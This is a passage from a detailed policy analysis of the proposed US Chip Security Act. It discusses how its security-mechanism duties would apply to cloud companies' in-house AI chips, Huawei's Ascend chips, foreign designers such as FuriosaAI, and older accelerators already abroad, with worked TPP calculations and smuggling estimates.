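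A small vendor can avoid most of that cost under the June amendment if its customers are easy to audit. Cerebras systems cost millions of dollars each and few sites have one, so they are easy to count. Groq and Cerebras also rent out computing time from data centers, and as US companies they could sign attestations for the machines they control abroad. Tenstorrent would have more trouble if Commerce decided that its cheap cards were datacenter products, because no one can regularly audit thousands of individual buyers.

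Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing Washington's new AI accelerator export rules* argues that BIS's January 2026 rule makes China a spillover market for big suppliers and restricts smaller ones there, but leaves Europe and Japan as normal destinations. The Chip Security Act would add a requirement in Europe and Japan too, where a start-up shut out of China would most naturally look for customers.

In September 2026, AMD and Nvidia asked the White House to help remove or soften chip provisions in the defense bill, including proposed changes to the Chip Security Act, according to Politico reporting relayed in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026). They argued that broad restrictions would speed up China's development of its own chips. That argument is stronger against a sales ban than against a security mechanism on a chip bound for Canada. But it has some force against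 such a mechanism on chips sold legally to China, where regulators summoned Nvidia in July 2025 over alleged security risks in the H20.

AMD's annual report gives some support to the case for the bill. AMD warns investors that gray-market chips may reach prohibited users and that its distributor audits and customer screening may not fully prevent this. Intel, Qualcomm and the start-ups appear to have said little in public about the bill under their own names. Intel and Qualcomm, like AMD, belong to the Semiconductor Industry Association, which has criticised the bill. However, a trade group dominated by large companies may not press for the small-vendor exemption that a start-up would want.

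## Chips that cloud companies design for themselves

Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta all design AI chips for their own data centers, and both versions of the Chip Security Act would cover those chips. The duty starts when a chip crosses a border, so a company that never sells its chips would still have to comply when it ships them to its own building in another country. Under the June 2026 amendment, compliance would be easy as long as the company keeps control of the machines. Google has started selling its chips to outside customers, and Amazon plans to follow in late 2027.

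### The four chip families

Google's chip is the tensor processing unit, or TPU. The current generation has two main versions, the 8t for training models and the 8i mainly for running them. Gupta and Mugazambi (2026), in *Inside the eighth-generation TPU*, give the peak speed of both at 4 bits. For the 8t:

TPP = 12,600 × 4 = 50,400

The rate for Amazon's Trainium3 comes from AWS's *Announcing Amazon EC2 Trn3 UltraServers for faster, lower-cost generative AI training* (2025), and the rates for the Maia 200 come from Microsoft's *Maia 200*. The figures below for Meta's chip, the Meta Training and Inference Accelerator (MTIA), are those Meta published in 2024 for the second generation. Meta has since announced faster successors.

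| Chip | Rate, in trillions of operations per second | TPP | Limits it meets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google TPU 8t | 12,600 at 4 bits | 50,400 | 3A090.a |
| Google TPU 8i | 10,100 at 4 bits | 40,400 or more | 3A090.a |
| Amazon Trainium3 | 2,520 at 8 bits | 20,160 | 3A090.a |
| Microsoft Maia 200 | over 10,000 at 4 bits | over 40,000 | 3A090.a |
| Meta MTIA, second generation | 354 at 8 bits | 2,832 | 3A090.a, through density |

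Even if the Google, Amazon and Microsoft rates turned out to assume sparsity, halving them would still give each chip a TPP above 10,000. The MTIA chip's TPP is below 4,800, but its die is only 421 mm², so its performance density is 6.7 and it meets the second test in 3A090.a.

The 8i's TPP may be twice the figure in the table. heise online's *Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators* gives 11.6 exaflops at 8 bits for a group of 1,152 chips, or about 10,070 teraflops per chip. If the 8i is as fast at 8 bits as at 4, its TPP is about 80,600.

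Trainium3's TPP is 4% below BIS's ceiling for easier China licences, and its memory bandwidth of 4,900 gigabytes per second is also low enough to qualify. Amazon might therefore be able to apply to sell it in China once it is commercially available in the United States. The date test in the Senate version of the AI OVERWATCH Act, as introduced, would probably rule that out, because Amazon has so far only rented out Trainium3.

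In November Google announced two more versions, the 8tx and the 8i Max. Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* describes the 8tx as built for "secure and confidential inference" by governments and regulated companies. If that means the hardware encrypts data, Google may have to classify the 8tx under 5A002.z, which the June amendment names and the May 2025 text does not. According to LeMagIT's *Puces IA : Google élargit sa gamme de TPU, pour les entreprises* (2026), both new versions suit private data centers more than Google's cloud. So the May 2025 text might miss one of the TPUs most likely to end up in other companies' buildings.

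### Why a chip that nobody sells can be covered

Under the Export Control Reform Act, sending an item out of the United States in any manner is an export, even without a sale or a change of owner.

Microsoft first installed Maia 200 in its US Central region, near Des Moines, Iowa, and plans to add more regions, according to *Microsoft Unveils Maia 200 AI Accelerator for Next-Gen Cloud Inference* (2026). A Maia server in Iowa needs no security mechanism, but if Microsoft ships it to its own data center in Ireland, the company has exported a covered product and the requirement applies.

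The shipping route matters because TSMC does its most advanced manufacturing in Taiwan. If a cloud company has its servers assembled in Asia and ships them directly to Europe, the shipment would be a reexport rather than an export from the United States, and the duty would apply only if the chips were subject to the EAR.

The 2025 drafts might have let some of these chips out, because their datacenter test looked only at marketing. The four companies would have had arguments of very different strength:

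- **Google** advertises TPUs to buyers, so it would have had no real argument.
- **Amazon** advertises servers with Trainium3 in its cloud, and Commerce could have treated this as marketing the chip. Amazon could have replied that it markets a computing service and the customer never receives a chip.
- **Microsoft** has a better case, because Microsoft (2026) presented Maia 200 as equipment for its own global cloud infrastructure.
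- **Meta** has the best case. It built MTIA for its own services, such as ranking posts and advertisements, and blog posts about the engineering don't offer the chip to anyone.

Oddly, Meta could then have shipped thousands of its chips abroad without a security mechanism, while a start-up selling a slower chip would have had to comply.

The June amendment removes most of this problem by covering products "designed *or* marketed" for datacenters. Microsoft describes Maia 200 as designed for AI inference and integrated into Azure, its cloud service, so it could hardly deny that the chip is designed for datacenters. A company could still argue that "not designed or marketed" excludes any chip that is either not designed or not marketed for datacenters. Meta would have the strongest case, because it designed MTIA for datacenters but doesn't market it at all. That reading would probably fail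 for in-house chips too.

### An example in Finland

Google has a large data center in Hamina, on Finland's south coast. Suppose it assembles racks of TPUs in the United States, sends some to Hamina, and later places others with a Finnish partner. Under the June amendment, each step would probably work out like this:

| Step | Does the duty apply? | Who would have to comply? | Would Google's attestation be enough? |
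|---|---|---|---|
| Google ships TPUs to its own building in Hamina | Yes, as an export | Google | Yes |
| Google moves some of them to another Google building in Finland | The move triggers nothing new | Google, as before | Yes |
| Google ships TPUs to a room it rents from the partner, and runs them itself | Yes, as an export | Google | Probably |
| Google ships TPUs to the partner, which runs them | Yes, as an export | Google, the partner or both | No |
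| Google hands TPUs already in Hamina to the partner | Yes, as an in-country transfer | Google, the partner or both | No |

Google designs, exports and operates the chips at Hamina, so it would have to comply whichever "categories of persons" Commerce chose. It wouldn't need a licence to send the chips to Finland. It could also certify that it has the secure control an attestation requires. That control has to last until disposal, a requirement that was not in the July 2025 draft. The addition is useful because old TPUs sent to a recycling company could end up anywhere.

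Under the May 2025 text, a signed statement might not have been enough, because the mechanism had to verify the chip's location. Google could still have complied fairly easily, since it runs both the TPUs and the network they connect to.

The rented room is harder to judge because the partner's staff would control the doors, the power and perhaps the security cameras, while Google would control the machines. Locked cages and alarms would probably make the room "sufficiently secure", but the amendment sets no standard for this.

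Once the partner runs the TPUs, Google can no longer certify that it operates them. The partner could allow audits, or Google could build location checks into its software. The partner might also sign its own attestation if Commerce found it reliable. But the amendment accepts attestations from a US-headquartered company, its subsidiary or another reliable entity "provided" that the US company certifies its own control. Read literally, that condition applies to all three, so a reliable Finnish company could attest only to chips that an American company controlled, which would make the third category nearly useless. Commerce would do better to apply the condition only to US companies and their subsidiaries.

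If the partner were American, such as Oracle, it could sign for the TPUs in its own Finnish data center. The easiest route therefore depends on the nationality of the chips' operator, even though the location and the risk of theft may be the same.

### Chips with more than one designer

These cloud companies all rely on other firms to help design or make their chips. The Taiwanese company MediaTek has joined Broadcom as a design partner for Google's eighth-generation TPUs, and TSMC makes them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google splits its TPU into two chips for the first time*. Broadcom had been Google's only design partner since 2015. Broadcom also works with Meta on MTIA. Hart (2026) reports in *Google Commits $12.2B to Marvell for Custom Silicon* that Google also has an agreement with Marvell to design chips for use with TPUs, along with a stock warrant worth up to $12.2 billion.

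In such a partnership, the cloud company typically decides what the chip should do and how its main parts fit together. The partner turns this plan into a physical layout, supplies ready-made blocks such as high-speed links, and may order the wafers from TSMC. Both companies could reasonably claim to be a designer of the chip.

No version of the bill defines "design" or requires Commerce to pick one designer, and for most purposes Commerce wouldn't need to. TSMC is exempt as a fabricator because it does not design the TPU. Supplying standard circuit blocks to its customers probably wouldn't change this, since a fabricator loses the exemption only if it designs the "respective" product. Broadcom and MediaTek don't own the factories that make the TPU, so the fabricator exemption wasn't meant for them. A partner that delivers finished chips might call itself a fabricator because it arranges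 the manufacturing, but if it also did the layout, it would count as a designer and lose the exemption.

The June amendment lets Commerce demand information for the record of chips and users from anyone "involved in the design", which plainly includes Google, Broadcom and MediaTek. Asking Google would be more useful, though, because Broadcom may not know whether a particular TPU went to Finland or Ohio.

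If Commerce wrote a rule that imposed the main duty on "the designer" of each chip, Google and Broadcom could each say the other was the designer. Google would be the sensible choice for a location check because it writes the software that runs on the TPU, and a design partner would have no practical way to attest to the location of chips it never controls. Commerce could avoid the dispute by binding the exporter, who could then contract with the designers for help.

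### How many chips leave their designer's control

Until 2026, customers could use TPUs only through Google's cloud. Google delivered the first TPUs to customers' data centers in the second quarter of that year, according to *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises* (Ghoshal, 2026). At that point, it earned little from these orders and kept most TPUs for itself or its cloud. *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’* (Haranas, 2026) reports that by the third quarter, TPU systems had become "a meaningful contributor" to Google Cloud's revenue growth. Google had also made agreements with Oracle and Crux AI to offer TPU systems.

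*Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max* (Vahdat, 2026) puts the number of Google's TPU customers at nearly 100, including AI labs, trading firms, retailers and universities. That count combines companies that rent TPUs in Google's cloud with those that have them on site, so it doesn't show how many are in each group. Meta, a rival chip designer, is one of the largest outside users. Tom's Hardware's *Google’s TPUs for AI workloads now run in Meta's data centers* reports that TPUs now serve AI models in production there. If some of those TPUs went to Meta's data center in Denmark, Meta could sign for them together with its own MTIA chips.

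Direct sales could grow quickly. Morgan Stanley expects them to bring Google $84 billion in 2027 and $108 billion in 2028, according to the Korean news report *TPU 사업, 경쟁사 2배"⋯구글클라우드, AI 칩 사업 키운다* (정, 2026). These forecasts don't separate American sales from foreign ones. Only foreign sales would matter for the Act, and Google doesn't appear to have published a figure for them.

Amazon is about a year behind. Its chief executive, Andy Jassy, said on an earnings call that Amazon would sell Trainium3 outside its own cloud in 2027 (Xie, Ahmad and Chu, *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon*, 2026). TechSpot reports that sales will start in late 2027 (*Amazon will sell its Trainium AI chips directly to customers*, 2026). Amazon is already testing Trainium in data centers that it doesn't operate, and plans to sell complete systems instead of separate chips (EconoTimes, *Amazon Tests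 Trainium in Third-Party Data Centers Ahead of Systems Rollout*, 2026). If the defense bill keeps the June timetable and becomes law this month, Commerce's final rule would be due at almost the same time as the first sales. Amazon could therefore build a location check into the system before it had any outside customers.

Trainium3 remains Amazon's current chip, and its successor is due in 2027. On 1 December Amazon also introduced Trainium3SR, which pairs Trainium3 with a second chip that holds data in very fast on-chip memory (Dotson, 2026, *AWS unveils Trainium3SR to bring faster inference*). A server with both chips is covered because it contains a Trainium3. Outsiders cannot classify the second chip separately until Amazon publishes its arithmetic speed.

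Microsoft and Meta do not appear to have announced any outside sales of Maia or MTIA, so for now most chips in these four families stay with American companies that could satisfy the June amendment by counting their own machines. Accepting such a count seems reasonable because a thief or smuggler would find a TPU awkward to use without Google's software and network equipment. This argument weakens as Google sells complete systems that work in anyone's building.

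### Chips that stay in the United States

No version of the bill covers a chip that stays in the United States while a foreign customer uses it over the internet, because renting out such a chip is not an export, a reexport or an in-country transfer.

Google can link 9,600 TPU 8t chips in one group, about 40 times the roughly 238 chips that would reach the 12,000,000 TPP threshold in BIS's November 2026 rule on data centers that serve Chinese companies. Suppose a Beijing company wants to rent 1,000 of these chips. If Google ships them to Hamina, Finland, for this customer, Google needs a licence and the chips need a security mechanism. If Google uses 1,000 chips already in Iowa, the Act requires nothing, and the licence rule doesn't seem to apply either, because Google isn't shipping any chips abroad.

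The drafters were aware of remote use. The June amendment requires Commerce to study ways of verifying whether someone has illegally diverted *or accessed* a covered product, but the duty that follows mentions only diversion.

Extending the duty to a TPU in Iowa would do little good, because a location check would correctly show that the chip was in Iowa. The government would need to know who was renting it, so it would have to make cloud companies check their customers' identities and owners.

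## Huawei, other foreign designers, and chips already abroad

The Chip Security Act would apply only to goods that US export law covers, so a chip could meet every threshold in 3A090 and still need no security mechanism. US export law probably covers the Ascend chips that Huawei designs and sells in China, but the US government has no practical way to make Huawei track them. The Act would apply to chips already abroad only when someone resells them or ships them to another country.

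### How a foreign-made chip comes under US law

The terms "export", "reexport" and "in-country transfer" limit the Chip Security Act's jurisdiction. Both versions of the Act take these terms from the Export Control Reform Act, which defines an export as a shipment of "an item subject to controls" under that statute and limits the other two terms in the same way. In practice, this means items subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

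BIS's *Part 734*, which sets the scope of the EAR, covers a foreign-made product if controlled US parts make up enough of its value, usually more than 25%. But most advanced AI chips come from factories in Taiwan, so what usually matters is the foreign direct product rule for advanced computing. It has three conditions:

1. The product falls under 3A090, 4A090 or one of the seven .z paragraphs for hardware.
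2. The product has a link to US technology. Either somebody made it directly from listed technology or software, such as chip-design programs, or it came from a factory where the whole plant or a "major component" is itself a product of US technology. A single machine can be a major component if production depends on it.
3. The seller knows that the product is going somewhere within the rule's destination scope, which is now anywhere in the world.

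Almost every advanced chip factory uses American machines, or foreign machines that depend on American technology, so the second condition is easy to meet. The third condition is met almost automatically.

The worldwide scope came from the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS kept this scope when it rescinded most of the rule in November 2026. A Google TPU shipped directly from Taiwan to Finland needs no licence. Under the older, narrower scope, it might not have been subject to the EAR at all, and the Chip Security Act would then have required nothing for that shipment. The Act's reach over chips shipped between allied countries therefore depends on a phrase that BIS could change by regulation.

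A foreign chip maker might also argue that the Act does not cover a chip's first shipment out of the country where it was made, because BIS often calls such a shipment an "export from abroad" and neither version of the Act uses that phrase. The argument would probably fail, because the EAR define a reexport as any shipment of an item subject to them from one foreign country to another.

### Huawei's Ascend chips

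Huawei publishes little about its 910 series, so the first two rates below are approximate outside estimates. Huawei announced the rate for the 950 in September 2025.

| Chip | Rate, in trillions of operations per second | TPP |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 910B | about 320 at 16 bits | about 5,100 |
| Ascend 910C | about 800 at 16 bits | about 12,800 |
| Ascend 950 | 1,000 at 8 bits | 8,000 |

Huawei's 910B, 910C and 950 all exceed the TPP threshold of 4,800 in 3A090.a, the 910B only narrowly. The 910C has about four-fifths of the H200's TPP. The 950 is newer but has a lower TPP than the 910C, which joins two processor dies in one package.

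BIS has reached the same conclusion about the 910 series. On 13 May 2025, five days after Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, BIS's *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025) listed the 910B, 910C and 910D as chips that meet the 3A090 limits. BIS presumes that companies made them in violation of the EAR. It gave three points at which somebody had probably needed a licence:

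- when the designer sent its design files to the factory;
- when the factory sent the finished chips back to the designer or seller;
- when certain companies on the Entity List, BIS's list of restricted foreign companies, took part in the transaction. Huawei has been on that list since 2019.

General Prohibition 10 then forbids everyone else to buy, sell, finance, store, use or service an item subject to the EAR if they know that somebody has violated the EAR in connection with it. A Malaysian bank that runs its software on Ascend servers could therefore be breaking US law without having exported anything. Lichtenbaum (2025), in *Unpacking The BIS Guidance On Chinese AI Chip Use*, points out that BIS was notifying companies both in the United States and abroad, which makes it harder for such a bank to claim it didn't know. BIS promised not to pursue anyone who obtains one of these chips only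 to test it or take it apart.

BIS wrote that the chips are "likely" subject to the EAR, but it did not prove that each one has a link to US technology. The research firm TechInsights found some physical evidence of a link in October 2024, when it took apart a 910B containing a die made by TSMC, whose factories depend heavily on US technology.

The November 2026 rule makes it harder for foundries to clear a Chinese designer's advanced chip. The Bureau of Industry and Security presents the rule as a way to oversee companies that want to use advanced factories in third countries, so the rule does little about Huawei chips made in China.

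If an Ascend 910C is subject to the EAR, a shipment from Shenzhen to Kuala Lumpur is a reexport, and a resale from one Chinese company to another is an in-country transfer. Read literally, both versions of the Act would then require a US-approved security mechanism even on an Ascend chip transferred between companies in Shenzhen, where Huawei is based.

Commerce could not enforce that against Huawei. Under the June 2026 amendment, a violation of the Act counts as a violation of the Export Control Reform Act, which can bring fines, prison and loss of export privileges. But Huawei already has very limited access to US goods, and BIS already presumes that its best chips are illegal, so these penalties would have little effect on it. Inspections would not work either. BIS officials abroad are supposed to respect the host country's laws as far as possible, and China would be very unlikely to let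 them count chips in a Huawei warehouse. In May 2025, China's commerce ministry warned that anyone helping to enforce the Ascend guidance might be breaking Chinese law.

A technical check would also fail, because ping-based location checks rely on firmware and secret keys inside the chip, and Huawei controls both. Even an accurate result would be of little use, because the June amendment is about illegal diversion *to* a country under a US arms embargo, and Ascend chips usually start in one.

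General Prohibition 10 already gives the United States some power over Ascend buyers outside China, especially those that need American banks, software or chips. The Chip Security Act would add a second violation for a product that BIS already tells people not to use.

### Other Chinese designers, and one in South Korea

BIS's list of Ascend chips is only illustrative. Crowell's *US Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* says the presumption also applies to similar Chinese chips, and BIS's wording supports this. The presumption covers any chip at the 3A090 level whose designer has its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, wherever the chip is made. That would include the fastest accelerators from Cambricon, Hygon and Moore Threads, and those that Alibaba and Baidu design for themselves. Slower Chinese chips are below the limits, so the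 Act does not cover them.

Cambricon has been on the Entity List since December 2022, so new US penalties would deter it little more than they would Huawei. Alibaba and Baidu have more to lose, because they have American investors and do business in many countries. But neither could easily let Commerce audit its Chinese data centers, even if its lawyers advised it to.

Designers in allied countries are in a very different position. FuriosaAI, a start-up in Seoul, designs an accelerator called RNGD, and TSMC makes it. The chip performs about 512 trillion operations per second at 8 bits on a die of about 653 mm²:

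TPP = 512 × 8 = 4,096

performance density = 4,096 ÷ 653 ≈ 6.3

The TPP is below 4,800, but the density puts the chip in 3A090.a. Sales to South Korea don't normally require a BIS licence, so FuriosaAI can normally sell RNGD at home without one. The chip would still need a security mechanism under both versions of the Act. The shipment from Taiwan to South Korea is a reexport, even if a Korean company designed the chip, another Korean company ordered it, and no American company took part in the sale.

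FuriosaAI would also have fewer ways to comply than an American competitor. It could sign an attestation only if Commerce found it reliable, and even then the June amendment might require an American company to control the chips. Its customers would probably have to allow audits or location checks. But Huizenga's amendment requires Commerce to explain how the rules will work in countries with strict privacy or data-localization laws, and to be flexible if those laws require it.

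Still, FuriosaAI would have good reason to comply, because it depends on TSMC and American design software and wants customers in the United States. The Act would therefore place the greatest burden on the foreign designers with the closest ties to the United States, though its sponsors are worried about other designers.

### The competitiveness review and the waiver

Under Huizenga's August 2025 draft, Commerce would assess every year how competitive foreign chips were. It could then issue a foreign direct product rule to bring those chips under US control, either to prevent diversion or to keep American products competitive. If there were still enough foreign chips to undermine the Act despite the rule, Commerce could waive the Act's requirements after giving Congress seven days' notice.

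This sequence makes sense because Commerce would first try to put the same burden on foreign companies, and lift it from American ones only if that didn't work. But the new power would have added little, because the existing foreign direct product rule already covers chips at the 3A090 level worldwide. Commerce could have used the new power for slower chips, or for chips made with other kinds of US technology. It could not have reached the chips American vendors would have most reason to fear, those designed with Chinese software and made on Chinese machines, because every foreign direct product rule requires some link to the United States.

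The June amendment drops this power but leaves BIS's general authority unchanged. It keeps the annual assessment but doesn't require Commerce to publish it or send it to Congress. It also makes the waiver much harder to use, because Commerce must show more than the supply of foreign chips and the notice period rises from 7 days to 30.

The waiver also has a drafting problem. It depends on a large supply of foreign chips "not covered by the requirements of this section". Huawei's Ascend chips would be the obvious example, but BIS has said that they are probably subject to the EAR, so the Act probably covers them. Under a strict reading, Commerce could not count them when deciding whether to grant a waiver. The drafters presumably meant chips that carry no mechanism in practice, and they could fix the problem by saying so in the text.

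The amendment also does not define a "foreign" product. If "foreign" meant made abroad, most of Nvidia's chips would count as foreign products. Commerce would surely go by where the designer is based instead, but it would still need a rule for chips with designers in two countries, such as the TPUs that Google develops with MediaTek.

### Does tracking help Huawei?

These clauses respond to the argument that security requirements could push foreign buyers toward Huawei. An Indonesian telecoms company buying a few thousand accelerators from AMD, for example, would have to accept inventories, audits or a signal to a trusted server, all required by a foreign government. It could avoid these requirements by buying from Huawei. Complying may cost little, but some governments will dislike the requirements anyway, and Huawei will probably mention them when selling its chips. The buyer may also worry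 that Washington will add conditions later.

The argument is weaker than it sounds because Huawei has had few chips to sell abroad. As head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year, most of them for China. Bloomberg reported a few months later that the company planned to make about 600,000 of the 910C in 2026. That was a plan rather than a count of finished chips, but it allows a rough comparison:

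600,000 × 12,800 = 7.68 billion TPP

About 55,000 of Nvidia's Rubin GPUs have the same total. This comparison favors Rubin because its TPP comes from 4-bit arithmetic, and the gap would be smaller in 16-bit work. Even so, a year of Huawei's planned output would equal a few large orders for Nvidia.

Huawei doesn't publish export figures for Ascend, and the known foreign deals are small. In May 2025 a Malaysian deputy minister announced a project that would use 3,000 Ascend chips, and the ministry soon withdrew the statement. If they were 910Cs, the 3,000 chips would match the speed of about 2,400 H200s.

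A buyer outside China also takes a bigger legal risk with an Ascend than with a tracked Nvidia chip. The Act might require the Nvidia buyer to count its servers twice a year, whereas just using an Ascend could violate General Prohibition 10. Many companies may decide that the US government would never pursue them, but a bank or an airline with an American business might not accept that risk.

For now, American vendors seem unlikely to lose many sales because of an inventory requirement. Pings are a more serious issue, since Newsroom America describes them as the toughest of the accepted methods. If Huawei or another Chinese company begins to export hundreds of thousands of chips a year, Commerce may have to choose between closer tracking and market share in some countries. The annual assessment would be useful then, if someone outside Commerce could read it.

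### An old A100 in Malaysia

The Act has no exemption for chips that left the United States before it became law. Both versions refer to products that somebody "reexports" or "in-country transfers", and these things can happen years after the first export. Suppose a Malaysian company bought A100s in 2022 and still has them when Commerce's rule takes effect:

| What happens to the A100s | Does the duty apply? |
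|---|---|
| They stay in the same data center, with the same owner and use | No |
| The owner moves them to another of its buildings in Malaysia for the same work | No |
| The owner sells them to another Malaysian company | Yes, as an in-country transfer |
| The owner ships them to Thailand | Yes, as a reexport |
| The owner stops using them for its own research and rents them out | Possibly, as a change of end use |
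| Smugglers took them to China before the rule, and they stay with the same user | No |
| A user in China sells them to another Chinese company | Yes in law, but not in practice |

A change of end use is easy to overlook because the chip neither moves nor changes hands. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS's November rule on data centers takes the same approach. It can apply when a data center abroad starts supplying large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies, even if its owner took no part in the original export. Whether an ordinary switch from research to rental counts as a change of end use would depend on how precisely the original paperwork described the use.

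The sale within Malaysia might now also need a licence, because the November rule covers transfers "to or within" the five added countries. A small Malaysian company selling five-year-old servers may not know about either requirement. Nvidia's tracking tool does not support the A100, so the buyer would probably have to agree to an audit or inventory.

Commerce would also struggle to find out about the sale, because it has to know whom to ask, and BIS has no complete register of where old chips went.

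BIS already has one way to pressure holders of old hardware. Some hardware needs a software licence key, which BIS controls in the same way as the hardware. If BIS adds an export licence requirement after the hardware has left the United States, later shipments of the key need an export licence too. In theory, BIS could make an inventory of the hardware a condition of renewing the key. This wouldn't work for chips that run without a key, and it would rest on BIS's existing powers rather than the Act.

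The November rule goes further by covering data centers that were already supplying significant computing power to Chinese companies when it appeared. They have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. Otherwise they may "face future export restrictions". In effect, BIS is using a company's need for new chips to control how it uses the chips it already has. Morrison Foerster calls some of BIS's claims about these existing data centers contestable, so this approach may be challenged in court.

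Congress could borrow the idea by requiring any foreign buyer of new chips to count its old ones. The June amendment may already require such a count from a US company that relies on an attestation. The company must confirm that "all covered integrated circuit products are accounted for", and "all" could include chips it shipped before the law. But if better mechanisms are introduced later, the amendment requires them only when somebody next exports, reexports or transfers a product. The August 2025 draft had no such limit, so Commerce could have tried to require upgrades on chips that never moved.

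In November 2023, BIS began requiring licences for chips sent to Chinese companies outside China, and it later moved part of that requirement into the Diffusion Rule. According to CM Trade Law's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), the decision not to enforce that rule left exporters unsure whether the older requirement still applied. BIS confirmed in mid-2026 that it did, but some Chinese subsidiaries in Southeast Asia may have received chips without a licence before then. The June amendment's mechanism would not flag those chips while they stayed in Malaysia, for example, unless Commerce named Malaysia a destination of concern.

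### How many chips are already out of reach

The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated in June 2025 that smugglers had brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. If all 140,000 were H100s, their combined TPP would be about 2.2 billion. Kessler's limit for Huawei's 2025 output comes to about 2.6 billion if every chip was a 910C. Smuggling in 2024 may therefore have given China almost as much computing power as Huawei could produce in 2025.

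Court cases make the middle of that range plausible. The $2.5 billion of servers in the New York case would contain roughly 40,000 to 70,000 GPUs if an eight-GPU server costs between $283,000 and $500,000. The lower price is based on the 600 Nvidia products that the Washington Examiner described, assuming those were servers. These are allegations, and court cases cover only the schemes that someone discovers. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026, still calls the smuggling large-scale.

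The legal stock abroad is much bigger. The research group Epoch AI estimated that the world's installed AI chips equaled more than 15 million H100s at the end of 2025. An earlier survey of large AI clusters, in which Epoch took part, found about three-quarters of their capacity in the United States. If that share held for all AI chips, the equivalent of nearly 4 million H100s was abroad, including those in China. The true figure could easily be a million or two higher or lower, because the survey covered only a fraction of the world's chips. Sales in 2026 have added to the total.

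After the rule took effect, most of those chips would need a mechanism only when their owners sold them. Companies often replace AI servers after about five or six years, so many H100s bought in 2023 should reach the second-hand market in 2028 and 2029, soon after Commerce's final rule would be due.
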